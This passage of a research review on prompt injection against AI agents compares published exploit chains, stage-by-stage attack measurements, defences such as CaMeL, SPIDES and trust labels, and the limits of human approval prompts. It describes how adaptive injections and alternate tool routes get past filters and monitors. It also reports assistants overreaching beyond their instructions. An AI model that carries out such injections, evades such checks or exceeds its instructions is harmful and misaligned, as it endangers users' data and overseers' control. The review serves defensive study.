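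The sample may also be biased towards attacks that outbound controls can stop. A researcher can demonstrate data theft safely by sending test data to a server and showing the log, whereas moving real money or damaging a customer's files would cause the harm being studied. Researchers also know that an image can carry data out, so they look for that route. Data theft may therefore make up a larger share of published attacks than of the attacks an agent's owner will face.

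*Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists CoSnitch as affecting both the consumer and business versions of Copilot, but breached.company reports that business customers were not exposed. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so breached.company's more detailed account is probably right. It also reports that the researchers learned of the flaw by questioning Copilot itself.

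### Use by criminals

Almost all of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers who told the vendor first, and the only case in the table where money changed hands was a game. Headlines can obscure this. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) covers ReLeak, but the "hackers" were Cato's researchers. breached.company found no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration with no reported attacks.

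However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The report is evidence of preparation, but it doesn't confirm a theft through any of the chains described here.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have trouble noticing an attack. SearchLeak's link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that screen links for phishing would have been unlikely to block it. Reprompt got past the security software on the victim's computer. The vendor may hold the only logs that show what the agent read and where the data went, and it can find an old attack only if it kept those logs and knows what to look for.

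## What measurements at each stage show

Published reports of compromises describe attacks that worked, so learning where attacks fail requires running many attempts and recording how far each one gets. Microsoft did this in a public competition with about 460,000 attacks on an email assistant. A laboratory study from October 2026 did the same with 900 runs on coding and general-purpose agents.

### What a single success rate hides

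For an email assistant, the attack success rate is the product of several probabilities:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{read})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{read})\times P(\text{call}\mid\text{missed})\times P(\text{right call}\mid\text{call}).$$

For an attack by email to succeed, the assistant must read the email, the defences must miss it, the model must make a tool call, and the call must do what the attacker wanted. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, similarly builds its end-to-end rates from separate rates for planting, retrieving and using a memory.

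The overall success rate of attacks doesn't show which stage is weak. If 1% of attacks succeed, the filter may be catching 99% of the emails while the model obeys all the rest, or the filter may be catching nothing while the model obeys 1%. The owner should worry about the model in the first case and the filter in the second.

A low attack success rate may not reflect any defence, because an attack can fail simply when the agent happens not to open the poisoned document. For this reason, *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, reports two success rates.

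An attack success rate of zero can also be wrong. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a filter that removes dangerous tools from an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The success rate measured by the benchmark fell from 40% to 0%, but in one episode the agent still reached an outside party through a tool that the filter had left in place and the benchmark did not check.

### LLMail-Inject

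*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft competition in which entrants wrote emails intended to make an assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Entrants could adapt their emails to the defences they faced. The published data record whether the assistant retrieved each email, whether the defences detected it, whether the model called the email tool, and whether the call had the right destination and content.

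*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, by Hashmi, Patel and Yin, reanalysed 461,640 of these submissions in September 2026. Attacks fully succeeded in 0.814% of submissions in the competition's first phase (roughly 3,000 emails) and 0.337% in its second (roughly 300). The table shows how far the submissions from both phases got.

| Where the submission ended | Share |
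|---|---|
| The assistant never retrieved the email | 1.84% |
| The defences detected it | 49.66% |
| Undetected, but no tool call followed | 46.80% |
| Tool call with the wrong destination | 0.27% |
| Tool call with the wrong content | 0.71% |
| Full success | 0.72% |

Nearly half of the attempts failed because they were detected, and nearly half because they didn't trigger a tool call. Only 1.7% escaped detection and triggered a call, and fewer than half of those fully succeeded.

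Hashmi and colleagues also publish the share of submissions that passed each stage. In the first phase, 50.62% of submissions escaped detection and 11.11% triggered a tool call. The 11.11% includes emails that the defences had detected, because the competition also recorded what the model did with those. Dividing the second figure by the first, which yields about 22%, therefore does not give the share of undetected emails that triggered a call.

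In the first phase of the study by Abdelnabi and colleagues, about 180,000 retrieved emails escaped detection, and 7,200 of them (4%) triggered a call. Of another 183,000 that were detected, 34,000 (19%) did.

The defences detected only half of the emails but more than four-fifths of those that triggered a call, so the overall detection rate understates how much the early defences contributed. They still missed 7,200 emails that triggered a call. Wording forceful enough to make the model issue a call may also be easier to recognise, though the counts alone can't establish this.

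Entrants could submit many similar drafts with little effort, so the success rate per submission doesn't show how often a persistent attacker eventually gets through. Better defences may not fully explain the fall in success between the phases, because nobody held the entrants or their attacks constant.

### Where detection seems most dependable

Hashmi and colleagues also tested how well a detector could predict the outcome of each stage. They trained it on the competition's first phase and tested it on the second. This setup resembles real use because a deployed detector faces attacks written after its training.

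They scored the detector by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose there are 16 real attacks, and a detector flags ten emails, eight of which are attacks. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

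The table also gives scores for a random split, in which the training and test emails come from the same mixture. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector predicts | F1, random split | F1, second phase | AUC, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the defences will miss an email | 0.814 | 0.413 | 0.455 |
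| Whether a missed email will trigger a call | 0.394 | 0.053 | 0.704 |
| Whether a call's destination is the attacker's | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.625 |
| Whether a call's content is the attacker's | 0.874 | 0.814 | 0.668 |

Detection performs very poorly before the tool call and very well after it, as measured by F1. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that early detection is necessary but brittle, and that detectors can more easily learn to check a tool call's arguments.

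The AUC scores are much closer, with the detector slightly better at predicting whether a call would happen than at predicting its destination. The large gap in F1 probably comes mostly from how common each outcome is. Among the undetected emails that triggered a call, roughly 84% had the attacker's destination, so a detector that flagged every call would score about 0.91. Only about 3.5% of undetected emails triggered a call, so flagging every undetected email would score about 0.07. The published F1 scores are close to these, at 0.939 for the destination and 0.053 for whether a call would happen.

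A better argument for checking the tool call, and the one behind Progent, is that ordinary software can read the destination directly. The software still needs information about which destinations the user wanted.

Hashmi and colleagues found some evidence that comparing an email with the user's request helps detect injections. On BIPIA, a separate collection of injections, adding these comparisons raised F1 from 0.183 to 0.733 when they set the detector to raise few false alarms. When they replaced some text specific to the competition in 500 attacks, recall fell from 0.928 to 0.916 for the detector with comparisons and from 0.824 to 0.554 for one that relied on wording and fixed rules.

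The comparisons did not help everywhere. On 1,272 attacks from an NVIDIA collection, the same low-alarm setting caught only 2.3%, and five ready-made detectors caught none. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model used as a judge, caught 75% with a similar rate of false alarms on harmless text. Early detection can therefore work better than the weakest detectors' results suggest, although this test did not include attackers who adapt to the judge.

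### Nine hundred runs, layer by layer

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separated what the model stops from what the agent software stops. Han placed a recorder between the two to capture everything they sent each other. The study combined three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five commercial Chinese models, and ran three versions of one attack 20 times against each combination.

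An AI judge classified every run twice. A person settled the 94 runs in which the two verdicts differed or the judge could not decide.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began but abandoned the attack partway | 124 | 13.8% |
| The agent software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model stopped nearly two-thirds of the attacks by itself. The software could only block what the model had agreed to do, and the model went along with the attack in 325 runs. The software stopped 82 of those, or a quarter, which is 9.1% of all attacks.

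Blocked actions were often retried by another route. If the software blocked one action but the attack later succeeded, the run counts as a successful attack, so the 9.1% leaves out some blocks. The quarter is more useful to an owner, because a block that only delays the attack protects nothing. That figure also shows the weakness of a check that doesn't cover equivalent routes.

The three agent programs stopped the attacks at different points. In this table, "stopped later" combines runs the model abandoned with runs the software blocked.

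| Agent program | Model refused | Stopped later | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

Models refused less often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but about half as many attacks succeeded in OpenClaw because its runs more often stopped at a later stage. In one set of 20 OpenClaw runs, the model Kimi K2.7-Code went along with the attack every time, but no attack succeeded. The same version of the attack succeeded in every Claude Code run with that model. Measuring only refusals would have made Claude Code look safer than OpenClaw.

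Claude Code ran with other companies' models in this study, so these figures do not describe Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Code also has no built-in support for the kind of messages between agents that the study used, so Han had to add it.

Han designed the attack to produce a spread of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible, so the 50.1% doesn't measure how often models refuse attacks in general. The comparisons between programs are more informative because each program faced the same three versions of the attack, though that is still a narrow test. Only one of the 15 combinations, OpenClaw with GLM-5.3, resisted all three.

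### Trust labels

Hermes probably did best partly because it labels each message from another agent with a warning that the sender is untrusted. OpenClaw's label only identifies how the message arrived, and Claude Code adds no label.

Han tested such labels only on Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One test replaced Hermes's warning with a milder label. The other two added warnings to tools and to stored memories, which Hermes had not labelled before. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

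| What the label marks | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from other agents | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tools | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stored memories | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small samples. But no successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%, which would be far too high for an agent with access to valuable data.

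Han also chose the combination because it had shown the greatest contrast between Hermes and the other programs, so the labels may have much less effect in other combinations. In the test on messages, the replacement label called the message "routine", so some of the 12 successes may have come from that reassurance and not just from removing the warning.

Han's study does not support a general ranking of defence layers, because it did not give the agent's other checks a test comparable to that of labelling incoming content, which Han calls the most decisive layer in the experiments. Labels also work only by influencing the model's output, like the marking techniques that Nasr and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks. Han used fixed attack procedures that did not adapt to the target's replies. The results support using labels, which add little overhead, but not relying on them.

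### Early and late defences

In both studies, most attempts ended early, at a filter or at the model's decision whether to act. This supports investing in defenses at the entry point, at least to reduce the number of attacks that later controls have to handle, but it doesn't show that later controls matter less. LLMail-Inject's recorded stages include no separate gate that could block a tool call, so its results can't show how many of the remaining attacks such a gate would have stopped. Han's study included the software checks of three existing programs, but not stricter designs such as CaMeL or FIDES.

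A smaller study suggests that a model can resist an injection on its own at more than one stage. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique marker in each injection and tracked it through 950 runs, including control runs without an attack. All five models tested read the injections in every attacked run. In one test, an agent summarised a poisoned page for a second agent. Two Claude models left the injection out of the summary in all 40 runs, so the second agent never saw it. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek each passed it on in all eight of their runs.

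The same DeepSeek model resisted all 24 attacks delivered through stored memory but none of the eight delivered through a tool's results. The average attack success rate against it would mislead anyone whose agent mainly uses one of those channels. Many of Wang's groups are this small, and some have only three runs.

Wang also tested whether an agent's behaviour gives early warning of an attack, by measuring how far each action had drifted from the user's task. In a test with GPT-4o mini, attacked and normal runs looked alike until the harmful action itself. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards would therefore detect the attack too late, while a gate that checks each call before it runs could still use the signal. However, a classifier trained on such features did no better than chance on kinds of attack absent from its training data.

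Tracing the source of an action worked better. Wang matched words in outgoing calls with text the agent had read earlier and correctly reconstructed the injection's path in all 22 compromised runs examined. This is evidence that late records are useful for investigation, but the test did not show that the method could block attacks without also blocking legitimate work.

The share of attacks stopped at each stage may differ for newer models. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *ANGLER* that an agent using GPT-4o engaged with injected web content 74.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. LLMail-Inject dates from 2025 or earlier, so its shares probably overstate how often a current model would act on an email that the filter missed.

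Injections succeed more often when attackers can retry and revise them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could adapt the injection over up to 64 attempts, success rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

Adapted attacks on the two most resistant agents in that test succeeded much more often when they aimed only to change the answer than when they had to change something in an application. The answer-only attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.5, and a gate on actions would not have caught the corrupted answers. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% with GPT-5.5.

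## What the defences cost in usefulness and attention

An outbound control and an action gate together would have stopped 11 of the 12 published compromises compared earlier. A company will keep such controls on only if its agent can still do its job. Under a strict control, the agent fails some tasks, takes longer on others, and stops during some to ask the user a question.

The least disruptive place to break an exploit chain depends on the product, because the same defence can interfere with one product more than another. Turning off network access barely limits a coding agent once it has downloaded the software a project needs, but it makes a browser agent useless. The two agents could therefore need different controls even if they had the same attack graph.

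The loss of usefulness also depends on how the system is built. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the loss from enforcement changes with the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each agent has. Systems that balanced direct communication against keeping the agents' contexts separate lost less usefulness, but there was a limit to how much a better layout could recover.

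### Blocked attacks and blocked work

Stopping the last few attacks can reduce an agent's usefulness the most. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans before it reads outside data. On AgentDojo, planning first left only four successful attacks in 949 runs. Adding information-flow control stopped those four, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. The control typically rejected plans that passed data from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, which many legitimate tasks also require. All four attacks were in the banking tasks, so a bank might accept that drop even if a travel company would not.

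*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from CaMeL's developers that show a loss of only seven points. Two of the filters on incoming text, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut task completion by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Progent reduced it by at most seven points.

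The cost depends partly on how specific the user's request is. If someone asks an agent to change an address and supplies the new one, a defence can work out in advance which action to allow. If the request is to do everything on a to-do list, the defence has almost no basis for deciding. On many such tasks, Progent and a similar defence called DRIFT permitted only tools that read data. This kept attacks rare, but an agent limited to reading can't complete most to-do items.

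### Eight defences on tasks that depend on outside content

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and judged that 34 could not support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has found so far. Existing benchmarks contained few such tasks, so they overstated how well defences that ignore outside content perform.

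A February 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o mini on a new benchmark, AgentPI. The benchmark is built around five kinds of dependence. The agent has to use a tool that the user named, copy a value from an earlier result, follow an if-then condition, make a calculation, or obey a document that the user told it to follow. Each kind has a matching attack. Wang and colleagues measured attack success, task completion without an attack, running time and token use. The table gives time and tokens relative to an undefended agent.

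| Defence | Running time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four that change only the prompt or text | 94–105% | 97–107% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% |

No defence did well on security, usefulness and speed together. The four text defences were quick and left task completion near its original level, but gave little protection. MELON and Progent stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to another tool or abused the user's instruction to follow a document. They did much worse against attacks that changed a value, a condition or a calculation, because the agent was allowed to make the resulting tool call.

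Progent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. It ran faster than the undefended agent only because it refused early, so its running time is misleading without the completion rate.

The test doesn't rule out a defence that does well on all three measures, because it used only one small model from 2024 and left out CaMeL and FIDES. Progent's drawbacks looked minor in AutoDojo but severe in this test, probably because the tasks differed, though the two teams may also have configured it differently. Results can vary this much between tests, so a company choosing a defence needs to try it on its own tasks.

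### Agents that work from screenshots

A policy can check the labelled fields of a tool for sending email. It has less to check when an agent operates a computer through screenshots, because the agent mostly clicks at positions on the screen, and the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Such an agent also normally looks at the screen before every step, and the screen may show untrusted content, which CaMeL's planner must never see.

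In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got around this by having the planner write a complete plan in advance, with branches for the screens the agent might meet. Each step of the plan has three parts:

1. A quarantined vision model describes the screen or locates a button.
2. Another isolated model compares that description with a condition the planner predicted, such as whether a cookie notice is showing, and answers yes or no.
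3. The interpreter takes the branch the planner wrote for that answer.

As in the original CaMeL, planted text can't add an action to the plan, but the plans became much longer because they had to cover so many possibilities. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches, compared with 41 calls and 40 branches for computer use. Roughly half of each plan went unused in a given run.

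Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The 57% figure is therefore relevant only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The comparison may also understate the loss, because the undefended agent was limited to 15 steps and scored well below its published result.

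The design based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES gave much the same protection and completed a similar share of tasks, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or about sixteen times as many as the CaMeL design. It used more because it called the planner again at every step and sent the whole history each time.

Some attacks on data remained possible. Misleading content on the screen could make the vision model report something false, and the interpreter would then follow a branch meant for a different situation. CaMeL normally uses policies to limit such damage, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because click coordinates carry no meaning a policy could check. They tried two kinds of cross-check instead, and attacks got past both. One check, in which a second model reviewed the first one's answer, raised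 token use to 6.57 times the undefended level. Broader checks also rejected more legitimate pages.

### Agents that browse the web

Browsers offer more structure than screenshots, and *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track information within a page. For example, it can treat a shop's own text as trusted and a customer's review on the same page as untrusted, and allow only the user and the shop to receive the saved card number. As in FIDES, the agent sees variable names in place of untrusted and private text. On a site where the user could have an account, the software asks the user before making any click that untrusted text might have influenced.

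A simpler rule would stop data from moving between sites, but people use browser agents partly to move it, for example to collect laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app. In Zverev and colleagues' benchmark, 22 of 56 ordinary tasks needed data to move between sites.

SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded, even though the attacker could choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. SOPGuard, which checks only data moving between sites, needed 0.22, but 53% to 73% of attacks got past it.

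These results assume that website owners label their pages, which is extra work for the benefit of other companies' agents. The results also assume that the user judges every approval request correctly, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

### Approval as a control

Human approval usually sits between the model's tool call and the software that carries it out. It can stop a message, a payment or a deletion, but it comes too late to prevent the agent from reading a malicious email, and it doesn't stop an image from loading when the answer appears.

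Many of the strict designs, including CaMeL, SPIDES and Meta's Rule of Two, rely on users to approve some tool calls. The software's checks may be deterministic, but once a call reaches the user, the protection depends on how carefully the user reviews it.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Plans come up less often and describe what the user is about to get, which may be why people read them.

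Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Neither of these facts explains the decline within sessions as easily as it explains the low overall rate.

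*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but an automatic reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. A person reviewing those requests would approve about a hundred for every one worth stopping.

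*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A guard that asks about five actions may protect the user better than one that asks about hundreds, because someone reviewing hundreds has stopped reading by the time a malicious action appears. This argument is based on modelling, but Anthropic's experiment found the same decline in attention in people.

Frequent prompts also lead users to switch the control off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's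 actions ran without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### Fewer prompts and better prompts

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes did things nobody had requested. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Another group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

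The rule-writers chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already caught anything serious. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group. The overreach came from the assistant, not from an attacker.

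Changing the contents of a prompt seems to help more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

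Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four displays. The fourth display stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action, and linked to the evidence.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
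| User's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, though the session had only 12 decisions and half the requests were unsafe. A real user, who might meet one attack in months of routine prompts, would have less reason to stay alert.

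Better prompts also take longer to read, so they are practical only in products that rarely show them. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take more than six and a half hours, compared with a little over three hours for the short description.

Companies have responded by giving the routine decisions to another model. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that its testers had mostly approved. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the outside content, so instructions planted in an email can't reach it directly. In an earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. A model reviewer is still a probabilistic control, and Trębacz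 and colleagues found that OpenAI's version could sometimes be misled into approving commands.

That leaves people to decide a smaller number of serious cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep those decisions from becoming automatic, such as adding deliberate friction, flagging low-quality approvals, and choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving. The last suggestion suits a company with separate payments staff better than a person using an assistant alone.

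### Three deployments compared

The table applies these costs to three common products. "Cheap" means that the product keeps most of its usefulness.

| Product | Link that is cheap to restrict | Restriction that would remove its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Rendering: load no external images | Injection: read no mail from outsiders |
| Coding agent | Outbound data flow: no network, or a short allowlist | Tool call: run no commands and edit no files |
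| Browser agent | Tool call, in part: ask before purchases and posts | Outbound data flow: contact no unfamiliar sites |

An email assistant can also ask for approval before it sends anything. This takes little extra attention when the user would read the draft anyway. Having to approve each message would defeat the purpose of a customer-service agent that answers hundreds overnight, so its owner would do better to limit which records it can read and whom it can write to.

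Codex follows the coding row by keeping network access off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can edit files and run commands in its workspace but needs approval to work outside that workspace or use the network. It can still look up documentation because web searches use stored results by default. This setup works less well for projects whose tests depend on an outside service.

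Restricting any link in a browser agent's exploit chain makes the agent significantly less useful, or more demanding of the user's attention, for at least some tasks. The agent can do research without any logins, as in Meta's example, but it needs an account and a way to pay if it is to shop or book travel. The user then has to either accept some interruptions or trust the model with the purchase.
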